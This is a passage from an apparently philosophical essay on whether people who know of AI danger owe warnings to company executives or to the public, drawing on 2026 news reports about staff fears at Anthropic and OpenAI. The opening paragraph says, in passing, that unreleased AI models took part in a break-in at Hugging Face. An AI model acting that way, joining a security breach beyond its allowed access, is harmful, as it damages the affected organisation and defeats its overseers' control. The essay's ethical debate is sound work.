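*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it was right, because unreleased models had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that responds to a warning by not releasing its strongest model may therefore leave much of the danger in place, while outsiders learn less about it.

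Researchers and executives at AI companies can do far more about the danger than most voters can, so someone might conclude that a rescue duty requires warning only them. On this view, they should be told because they can act, and members of the public who lack that ability have no similar claim. This is a narrower version of the argument for writing to officials privately, and it suits a danger that a few companies create.

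One objection is that insiders already know about the danger. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon's account, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks added that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but would rather race than slow alone. Each also knows that slowing alone would leave most of the danger, because the other would continue. Telling them again that the race is dangerous would not change what either has reason to do, but a rule that binds both would.

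This reply is largely right about the general danger, but it understates how much executives can do. OpenAI slowed down twice in about two months without waiting for its rivals, though it meant both pauses to be temporary. Each time, it was responding to a fact about its own systems.

Insiders also differ in what they know. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach. Someone who understood those signs and took them to Altman might have prevented it, and no public campaign could have done so as quickly. An engineer with a new test result should therefore start with the people who can stop the model, and seek outside pressure if those people carry on.

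The philosophy lecturer, by contrast, knows only the published arguments, so she has nothing new to tell OpenAI's executives. If she can help at all, it is by reaching a student who might join the field, or voters who might demand the rule the companies say they need.
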